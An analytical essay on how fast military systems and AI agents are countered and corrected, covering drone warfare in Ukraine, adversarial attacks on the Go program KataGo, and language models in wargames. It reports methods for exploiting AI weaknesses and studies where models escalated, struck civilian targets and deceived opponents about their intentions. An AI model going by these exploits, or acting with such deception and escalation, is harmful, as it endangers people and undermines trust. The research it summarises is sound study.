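Some Ukrainian drone units have their own programmers, while others must ask a manufacturer for each change. Patt told Congress that the first group achieved about 50% "efficiency" and the second struggled to reach 20%. This is the most direct comparison of local and distant correction in the war, and local correction did much better. But Patt does not define efficiency, and his source for the figure is Watling, cited in the same footnote as the Excalibur numbers. Units that can attract programmers probably also have better pilots, more money and more drones, so some of the gap would remain even if every unit had a programmer.

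Seven Ukrainian companies made drones in 2022, and more than 500 did in 2025. This gives units many designs to choose from and preserves the kind of disagreement that organisations in March's simulation lost when everyone copied the official beliefs too quickly. It also leaves crews with what Ukrainians call a "zoo of drones", with different parts and training for each type.

Ukraine has increased central direction as a result. It created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and its manufacturers have begun to standardise their designs. A government scheme awards units points for confirmed strikes, which also gives central authorities data on which drones work. One of Molloy's interviewees said the aim was to take whatever worked in one unit and spread it across the force.

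Russia's system has been slower to adapt in some cases. American HIMARS rockets hit depots and command posts behind Russian lines through the first year of the war, and jamming seriously reduced their accuracy only in the second. But Russia already had strong electronic warfare forces, which Watling said in January 2024 had given it a significant advantage throughout the war, according to RUSI's *Military briefing* (2024). Once Russian specialists had found a countermeasure, many jammers along the front could apply it, and JDAM bombs lost accuracy within weeks.

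Russia has organised its drone crews in a similar way. The Rubicon Centre, a specialist formation under the defence ministry, hunts Ukrainian drone operators and jammers instead of using all its drones against infantry and vehicles. Forces News, reporting on a RUSI study, lists this among Russia's lessons from the war. Killing an experienced crew does more lasting harm than shooting down its drone, because much of Ukraine's learning happens in its crews.

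In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian drones were cutting supply routes near Pokrovsk. A Ukrainian serviceman said the drones hit two or three vehicles a day on one highway, and soldiers had to carry supplies forward on foot. Ukraine's decentralised units had helped to invent this kind of drone warfare, but Russia was using it more effectively there.

Fibre-optic drones are the clearest evidence that decentralised forces do not always adapt better. According to one of Molloy's interviewees, a Ukrainian company built one in 2022, two years before Flash saw the Russian ones. But 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, the company could not pay for mass production by itself, and domestic fibre production only grew from nothing in 2024 and 2025. Both countries bought spools from China, so Russia's advantage in 2024 seems to have come from deciding earlier to field the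 drones in large numbers. Ukrainian engineers could copy the Russian drone in a week because they already knew how to build one.

The centre therefore matters most after somebody has found a countermeasure that has to be manufactured. A unit with a programmer and a laptop can change a frequency setting itself, but supplying thirty kilometres of glass fibre per drone requires suppliers, money and a decision to stop buying something else.

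This partly supports the prediction that correction time grows with the number of approvals. Ukrainian gunners could not change an American shell, and their complaint had to go through their own command, the Pentagon and a manufacturer, while drone crews could sometimes fix the problem the same week. But the weapons also differ physically, since the receiver in a sealed artillery shell is hard to replace at the front. Russia's quick response to JDAM shows that a centralised force can adapt fast when the countermeasure works with equipment it already has.

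The course of the war doesn't settle who learns faster either, because it also depends on manpower, money and foreign supplies. By June 2026 Watling thought that Russia's combat performance was waning and that Ukraine's gains had shifted the war in its favour, according to RUSI's *Russia Is Showing Signs of Weakness in Ukraine. So It Hits Harder* (2026). The jet-powered Gerans and the more accurate bombs came later that year.

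### Counter and correction times

The share of time in which a method works is C/(C + K), where C is the time the opponent takes to counter it and K is the time the owner takes to correct it. The JDAM case is the best-sourced because a single Ukrainian assessment dates the introduction, the countermeasure and the first fix. From mid-February to mid-May 2023 is about 13 weeks. The table counts "within weeks" as two to six weeks and the rest of the 13 as correction time. For Excalibur, it uses Patt's six weeks and the roughly 30 weeks from January to August. For radios, it assumes a correction time of one week, the fastest pace Molloy's interviewee suggests.

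| Method | Counter time C | Correction time K | Share of time it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDAM, first round | 2 to 6 weeks | 11 to 7 weeks | 15% to 46% |
| Excalibur, 2023 | 6 weeks | at least 24 weeks | 20% at most |
| Radio, Patt's testimony | 13 weeks | 1 week | 93% |
| Radio, Patt in Defense One | 3 weeks | 1 week | 75% |

The correction time in the radio rows is uncertain, and if it were four weeks instead of one, the shares would fall to 76% and 43%. American forces might do worse. Patt told Congress that the Pentagon's security approval for software can take months or years. If it took six months, a radio that the enemy countered after three would work a third of the time. Richard Murray, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, told the same hearing that cycle time was one of the most important measures of military software, according to the record in the House Armed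 Services Committee's *Too Critical to Fail* (2024).

The formula understates how well JDAM worked. By its measure the bomb worked 15% to 46% of the time, but the hit rate stayed above 60% for much of 2023. Jammed bombs still had their motion sensors, and many landed close enough. The improved system of May also seems to have lasted longer than the original. The formula measures how long the enemy has no countermeasure, but a partial countermeasure may prevent only a few hits.

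Excalibur's hit rate fell gradually, so its average was higher than an early, sudden drop would have given. If the rate had stayed at 55% for six weeks and then dropped at once to 6%, it would have averaged about 16% over 30 weeks. A steady slide from 55% to 6% over the same 30 weeks would have averaged about 31%. The average per shell was probably higher still, because crews fired most of their shells while the shells still worked. A formula that counts weeks ignores the fact that forces abandon failing weapons.

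It also treats C as set by the opponent, although the owner can partly influence it. Frequency changes can be made quickly, but opponents also counter them quickly. Fibre-optic control took years to produce in quantity, but about 130 weeks after its first documented use, nobody had found a way to jam it. Even if Ukraine or Russia needed half a year to replace it, it would have worked for over 80% of the time. Choosing a method that is hard to counter can therefore be worth more than updating one that is easy to counter every week.

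Published cycle lengths can also be misleading because they include changes that don't work. Molloy reports that Ukrainian makers need four to six weeks for a major change to a long-range drone, but K is the time it takes to make a change that works. The decline in the FP-1's success rate lasted much longer than six weeks, so either Fire Point's modifications did not restore it or Russian defences kept improving at the same pace.

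A low hit rate can also be good enough. Ukraine's launches of long-range drones grew from 110 in January 2024 to 7,000 in March 2026, according to Molloy. If 10% got through in both months, the number arriving would have risen from 11 to 700. Between January and May 2026, Ukrainian strikes hit at least 15 refineries and took nearly 40% of Russia's primary refining capacity offline. A few months earlier, RUSI had judged the campaign bleakly, based on the share of drones that arrived and the damage they did to protected targets. But refineries burn easily, and Ukraine could still hit them while losing nine drones in ten.

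## Game programs and sensors beaten by opponents who study them

Researchers can freeze a game program, train an opponent against that exact copy and play a thousand games under the same rules. Wars don't allow such controlled tests. For example, nobody can rerun a month of the war in Ukraine to find out how a shell would have performed without jamming. The most thorough tests of this kind have used KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

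In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player removes an opponent's connected group of stones from the board by filling every empty point next to it.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network rates each possible move in a position and estimates the chance of winning. The program then looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. It follows a promising move, a likely reply and so on until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result affects which line the search follows next. Each pass is called a "visit". Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits a move.

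KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network learned to imitate the moves that its search preferred and to predict the winner, and the improved network then played more games. By 2022 this training had taken over 15,000 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). Self-play always gives KataGo an opponent as strong as itself, but KataGo practises only the positions that two copies of it reach, so an opponent may still be able to trick it in other positions.

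### Training an opponent

Wang and colleagues gave their attacking program "gray-box" access, meaning it could have KataGo's network evaluate any position but could not see the numbers inside the network. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any player. It began by playing at random against frozen copies of KataGo, first an early version and then stronger ones as it started to win. It learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

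A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo's estimates put it far ahead. The scoring rules in use did not give KataGo the areas where the attacker still had a few stones, so KataGo lost. The attacker trained for only 20 GPU-days and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo limiting when it may pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

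The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched version of KataGo, using 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo itself. With KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, the new attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the ordinary one. Raising KataGo's search to ten million visits cut the attacker's win rate only to 72% over 50 games, and at that setting KataGo would need more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

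The attacker beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals, but it plays poorly against other opponents. It played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it, and any professional would too. A single scale of playing strength therefore cannot predict these results.

### Why a ring of stones works

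The second attacker first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. Over a hundred or more moves, the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside or by breaking out, and Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might find such a move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

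David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that Go programs like it misjudge groups of stones that loop round and connect to themselves. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing one or two stones so that the ring no longer closed. The score and the best move stayed almost the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Wu thinks the network has learned a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play did little to correct this. Human players count the empty points around a group in the same way whether or not it forms a ring.

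### People copy the method

Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records. Without a computer's help, the researcher won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. The researcher also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

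The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. The human expert understood the idea and could adjust it to a new opponent. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this weakness before. Finding it took a machine and thousands of GPU-days, after which a skilled player could learn it from game records.

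### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring of stones. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits a move, still by capturing rings.

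Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two defences of their own. They judged each defence by training a new attacker against it.

The developer's defence used hand-picked practice positions, which by then made up a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. Tseng and colleagues' first alternative was to train KataGo against the latest attacker, then train the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeat this for nine rounds. Their second was to use a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, whereas KataGo's convolutional network works from small neighbourhoods. They trained the transformer from scratch to about the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

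| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
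| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the attackers in the table won with rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but people find all these variants about equally easy to handle. The defended programs had learned to handle the rings they trained on but failed on new ones. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

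The defences did make attacks harder. One newly trained attacker won 81% of its games against the arms-race version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The arms-race version was also worse at ordinary Go, losing about two-thirds of its games to the undefended original when both used 4,096 visits.

The transformer result is harder to interpret because this program had much less training than KataGo. The 467% figure also includes the compute already spent on the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. Still, the convolutional network can't be the only cause of the weakness if a transformer shares it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that faces only copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

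### Where matters stand

The most promising later result on the ring is from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), where mixing the two types of network cut the attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. But the test used 24 recorded games from the original attacker, and the KataGo work shows that such a test is a poor guide to how a network will do against a new one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cited the KataGo attack as an example of such weaknesses in December 2025. KataGo's developers are still training it, and there seems to be no published evidence that a later network withstands a newly trained attacker.

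*VGC-Bench* (2025) trained agents to play competitive Pokémon, and the best of them won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. The researchers then trained a new opponent to beat the strongest agent from each of four settings, and each opponent won about 100% of its games. Strong human players could also adapt to an agent and beat it after enough games in a row.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a better record for an agent trained only by self-play, which ranked first for two months on the public ladder of a strategy game with hidden information. This is good evidence that the agent is strong against people playing to win, but weaker evidence that it is hard to exploit, because KataGo had been in public use for about three years before anyone found the ring weakness.

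### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tried to make finding weaknesses part of training a few years earlier. Its program AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of the map. Self-play, in which an agent trains against itself, works poorly in this game because the agent can forget how to beat its earlier versions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to an agent playing rock-paper-scissors that switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving.

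Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the remedy, a league of agents with different jobs, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Main agents try to beat everyone and practise most against the opponents that beat them most often. Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for ways to beat them. League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. Exploiters don't need to be good in general, and the researchers periodically reset them so that they would search for new weaknesses.

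In a simplified experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Elo predicts the odds of winning from the gap between two players' ratings, and the 284-point gap between the lowest and highest ratings here means the stronger side should win about 84% of games.

AlphaStar's full league had 12 agents, each using 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, a total of nearly 17,000 chip-days. Few other groups can afford that. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce the league while consuming training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate and generating it at about a seventy-third. The team had to shrink the league to one main agent and four exploiters.

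AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it played under an anonymous account, so opponents could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how well it would hold up under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who praised the program, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A stricter test would be to freeze the finished AlphaStar and train a new attacker against it, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. There is some evidence that training against varied opponents helps. In a two-player game studied in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), almost all the selected policies that had trained against another player were harder to exploit than one that had trained alone.

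### The Marines and the robot

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst and Army veteran, describes a military version of the problem in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected.

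All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. Business Insider reports that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. The system had learned to recognise walking people, and after six days of helping to train it, the Marines could guess what its training had not covered. They didn't need a copy of the software or thousands of attempts to do this.

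Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre this anecdote, and the published accounts give no date for the test and no detection rate for people walking normally. Eight successes out of eight is a small sample, and six days is very little training. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023. The test also ended when the Marines won. A second test against the Marines, after the developers had added somersaults and boxes to the training data, would have shown much more about the system's chances against an enemy.

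### From games to war

Wang and colleagues' attacker had advantages that an enemy in war would usually lack. It could query KataGo's network freely, and it trained for 545 million steps without being harmed by the games it lost. An army that looks for a gap in a sensor by trial and error loses people and equipment, though it can reduce those losses by practising on captured equipment or a similar commercial product. Secrecy would give limited protection, since the human expert learned a method on one Go program and used it against others. Six different Go programs proved vulnerable to rings, so an army that buys targeting software from several companies may get the same weakness from all of them if the companies use similar training methods.

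The attacker also learned after every game whether it had won. Feedback in war is often worse. A force that hides its launchers under netting may not know whether the enemy's software missed them or the enemy spent its missiles elsewhere. Weaker feedback should lengthen the counter time C. The Marines had clear feedback because they could tell whether they had touched the robot.

Go's rules limited what the attacker could do. An enemy in war can also jam the link, send false signals or bomb the computer, and Tseng and colleagues argue that open-ended settings will probably be harder to defend than Go for this kind of reason. But a force under attack has options too, such as posting a sentry or adding a radar. In Go, even a beginner sitting next to KataGo could have saved the ring of stones at the right moment, but would have had to know when that was. Tseng and colleagues define robustness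 partly by whether a person could do better than the system at a point chosen by an all-knowing observer. An officer would have to choose that point without such an observer, while the display showed a 99% chance of winning.

The biggest difference from war is that KataGo could not change while the attacker studied it. Researchers often make this simplification, and *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains a poker program to exploit weak players, calls it a "standard assumption" that these opponents do not adapt. In war, the owner of a beaten system can retrain it, and the Go experiments suggest that the retraining itself takes relatively little compute. Over the nine-round arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. If time were proportional to compute, the time to find an attack, C, would be 18 times the correction time, K, and the program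 would work about 95% of the time (18/19).

But the researchers always had access to the latest attacker, so KataGo could train against it immediately. A force in war would first have to collect enough examples of the failure, which would probably make K much longer.

An older model kept in reserve could help fill the gap. The ring attack was much less effective against a much older version of KataGo, apparently because that version played many unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its stones. But that version was a weaker player with its own flaws, and an earlier version of the same attacker had beaten it easily. The older model would protect a force only until the opponent had practised against it too.

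## Language models as staff officers and opponents in wargames

KataGo needed a huge amount of training and can play only Go, but a large language model can join a wargame without special training because it can read the scenario and rules as ordinary text and write orders. Military schools and researchers have tried such models as advisers to human teams and as players. A bad adviser misleads its own side, while a model that plays the enemy can do harm more slowly, by getting Blue used to an opponent who behaves unlike the real one.

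### An adviser at the U.S. Army War College

On 18 July 2025 the U.S. Army War College ran a wargame about the Pacific for officers training to serve in theater army headquarters, which direct army forces across a region. One team could consult Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network (Wilcox and Metcalf 2026, *AI Command and Staff*).

The organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a plan. The plan didn't account for resource limits, but it looked sound and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised that those limits made it unworkable. One of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of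 the delay.

The omission is the easier fault to fix. Before anyone sees a plan, ordinary software can add up the fuel, ships and missiles in it and compare the totals with what the force has. That check would not help with a player who keeps trusting a plan after the team has found the flaw.

Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence, which they call "anecdotal and experiential", is limited to one team in one game. They give no result for a team that planned without Donovan, and people planning without AI also write plans they can't supply. Survey experiments with far more participants are better evidence of how common automation bias is.

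The 30 minutes count towards correction time. The team noticed fairly quickly because the shortage would have shown up whatever the enemy did. A plan that fails because the enemy expected it is harder to diagnose. An enemy could well have expected this plan, since anyone could query GPT-4o in July 2025. An opponent who described the same situation to the public version might get a similar plan, much as KataGo's attackers could consult its network. Secret data and different prompts would make the two plans diverge, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

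Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult a model, and that training show them how models fail. They also advise users who feel they are losing their grasp of the plan to stop and work without the software. The first recommendation would help because, as March's simulation suggests, officers who have formed their own views still have a basis for disagreeing with the software.

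A more favourable article in Small Wars Journal describes a November 2025 wargame at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College, where AI increased the planners' output and helped novices apply doctrine in more depth. Novices may well gain the most from such help. But an enemy can read American doctrine too, so a plan that follows it more closely is not necessarily harder to anticipate.

### Whether models can handle the unprecedented

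Wilcox and Metcalf also argue, more broadly, that language models reason only inductively, by predicting from past examples. They say command requires abductive reasoning, by which they mean drawing conclusions about a problem that has no precedent. In their view, this limit follows from how the models work, and prompting cannot overcome it. If they are right, an opponent could defeat an AI adviser by doing something new.

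Wilcox and Metcalf give the example of a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army strategists on a basic course drafted an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of the students' proposals dealt with Taiwan, and Donovan did not bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model had no basis for raising Taiwan, because the scenario had not mentioned it.

The example doesn't support the claim. American strategists have written about a war over Taiwan for decades, and GPT-4o's training data must have included much of it. The model and the students both failed to mention something well known. Wilcox and Metcalf do not describe anyone asking Donovan what the proposals had left out, which would have been a simple test of whether prompting could help.

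Wilcox and Metcalf also cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War, and infer that software that relies on patterns cannot make such decisions. But if past decisions hold no useful pattern, an officer's experience shouldn't help much either, and their argument relies heavily on experience.

Much of what surprises armies is a new combination of familiar things. Wire-guided missiles and small remote-controlled aircraft are both decades old, yet drones guided through fibre-optic cables surprised both armies in Ukraine. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI can combine existing concepts into new patterns. That may be enough to produce a plan the enemy has never seen.

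The Go experiments are evidence that machines can find new methods, because the ring method seems to have been new when a program found it. But that program could learn from the result of every game, which neither a staff planning a war nor a language model answering from its training alone can do. So these advisers may be limited in practice even if the argument from their design fails.

GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time of the War College games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in simulated nuclear crises. The models constantly used what philosophers generally call abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to the explanation that best accounts for it. For example, when an opponent's actions kept differing from its announcements, one model considered whether the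 cause was deception or poor impulse control, and recommended assuming deception.

This counts against the claim that language models can't do abductive reasoning in the usual sense, but it doesn't show how well they cope with situations that have no precedent. Payne deliberately gave them a recognisable Cold War setting and notes that a wholly unfamiliar one would test something else. A direct test would use a weapon or tactic that appeared after the model's training data ended, and have judges compare the model's proposals with officers' without knowing which were which.

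### Models playing against copies of themselves

Early tests of language models as players used models that their developers have since replaced. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations over 14 turns, with one model controlling all eight in each run. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Runs began with an invasion, a cyber-attack or no crisis.

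The team scored each action by severity, from minus 2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to about 26 even in runs without a crisis. The simulated nations often entered arms races and, rarely, launched nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people, which that study did not do. More than a hundred national security experts played a fictional U.S.–China crisis in teams, and models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams facing the same choices. Payne summarises the result as models being significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues more cautiously reported considerable overall agreement, with differences in particular actions that depended on the model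 and its instructions. The models' simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Describing the players in the prompt as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference, which suggests that models may be poor at imitating a particular enemy.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera and colleagues' code to study which targets models choose. One model again controlled all six nations, which fought an air conflict over 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals, and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations. Each model played 30 runs.

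| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian targets, so any number above zero matters, but the numbers are far below chance. In each run, six nations each took three actions a turn for 14 turns, a total of 252 choices. Five of the 30 options were civilian strikes, so random choice would produce an average of 42 per run. Drinkall points out that half of the options were strikes of some kind, which may have encouraged violence, and that the benchmark has no human baseline.

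The models chose more harmful strikes as the runs went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate a death toll for each type of dual-use and civilian target, and the average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. An opponent might exploit this trend by prolonging a crisis. However, this kind of experiment cannot show whether a model learns about a rival, because every rival is the same model. Lamparth and colleagues' game could not show this either, because it lasted only two moves.

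### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, pitted different models against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options. Each option had a hidden value, ranging from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, with all-out conventional war at 100 and a first tactical nuclear strike at 450. Territory generally shifted towards the side that chose the option with the higher value, with wider gaps shifting more, and a lead of five points ended the game.

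Before acting, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action and announced an intention, which could be false. The software showed it the opponent's announcements and actions from the last five turns, along with a record of major deceptions that faded slowly. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an "accident" would raise that action by one to three steps, and only that model was told of the accident.

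Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The table's win counts exclude these self-play games. Forecast errors are in points on the hidden scale.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | 6% |
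| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | 8% |

With so few games, the win rates could easily change in a larger tournament. Payne also notes that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the players were told that their survival was at stake.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents raised its choices of 725 and 950 to that level. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules explain part of it, because players won by taking territory, a concession could only lose them territory, and the score did not count civilian deaths.

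### Whether the models learned each other's habits

The models adapted to some extent. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 often threatened stronger action than it took. In its assessments, Claude described GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer and recommended pressing harder. Claude won all three games they played without a deadline. In an earlier study that Payne summarises, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates but both do badly if both cheat. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, and the models referred to the other player's strategy when explaining their choices.

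The forecasts in the nuclear games were fairly accurate, but that is weak evidence of learning. Players in such games often repeat themselves, so always predicting a repeat of the opponent's last action might have worked nearly as well. Forecast errors that shrank as a game went on would be better evidence, but Payne does not report how errors changed during a game or how the forecasts compared with that simple rule.

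The models missed some of their opponents' habits that were visible in the record. Below the nuclear level, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle levels, where nuclear use begins, its actions exceeded its announcements 70% of the time, but its opponents did not adjust. GPT-5.2 attributed the gap to poor self-control, while Payne reads it as a deliberate strategy. No player told its opponent about an accident, and players interpreted their rivals' accidents as intentional.

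The models also made mistakes when they relied on an opponent's past behavior and the opponent changed. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude held 3.98 of the five points it needed. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, so Claude thought its resolve was weakening and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike instead and won the game. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but still forecast something milder. Israeli officers made a similar mistake with the SIM cards in 2023.

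Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether it did so intentionally. His clearest example is a game with a 20-turn limit. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional attack. On turn 19, it announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and this time chose the action it had announced, which an accident then escalated to strategic war. The rules revealed each turn's announcements only after that turn, so Gemini saw this one too late to react.

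The deadline offers a simpler explanation. Near the end of a game the opponent has little or no time to respond, so a losing player has less reason to hold back. GPT-5.2 wrote much the same in a game over mineral rights, saying that it was behind and had no future turn in which to recover. Both players knew the deadline, so an opponent could have predicted the change from the rules even though nothing in GPT-5.2's past behaviour suggested it. Van Riper reasoned similarly in 2002 when he inferred from Blue's ultimatum when it would attack.

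### A model as Red against people

In November 2025 George Mason University's National Security Institute tested a language model in a wargame, where it played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). Wolfe calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0", which probably means GPT-4 or GPT-4o, since OpenAI has no model of that exact name. The game began with a Russian drilling platform anchoring in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort.

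The organisers prompted the model to weigh Russia's priorities and its main institutions, and to subtract a penalty for actions likely to provoke NATO, displease China or cause unrest at home. The allies had 30 minutes a turn to agree on a response. The game ran for five turns, which together covered about a day of crisis according to one part of Wolfe's report, or about a day each according to another.

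Red caused the allies difficulty. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. It also ordered deniable underwater operations. The allies split between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared a defeat in the media.

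Some of Red's moves, though, would have been impossible or baseless in reality. The model cited the 1974 SOLAS treaty on safety at sea to justify a safety zone around the platform, but the Latvian attaché pointed out during play that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. The model may have got the treaty wrong, although a false legal claim is also a plausible Russian tactic. It also offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

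The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found Red's use of ambiguity realistic, but thought Red was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step, and it raised the pressure gradually. Some participants felt that it did this regardless of NATO's actions, which made its behaviour seem "pre-determined rather than responsive". Wolfe traces this partly to the prompt. For instance, a military action by NATO raised the defence ministry's influence on Red's decisions by only 0.1, too little to change Red's behaviour. The game had no human Red team for comparison, so the ratings show whether experts found the model plausible, but not whether it predicted Russian behaviour better than a person would.

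Red therefore surprised Blue with individual moves but hardly ever with its overall approach. Payne's models look like the opposite case, since they used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. Differences in the rules help reconcile the two results, because Wolfe's model was penalized for escalating while Payne's models gained territory by it. Whether a model playing Red seems too cautious or too reckless may depend as much on the incentives written into the game as on the model.

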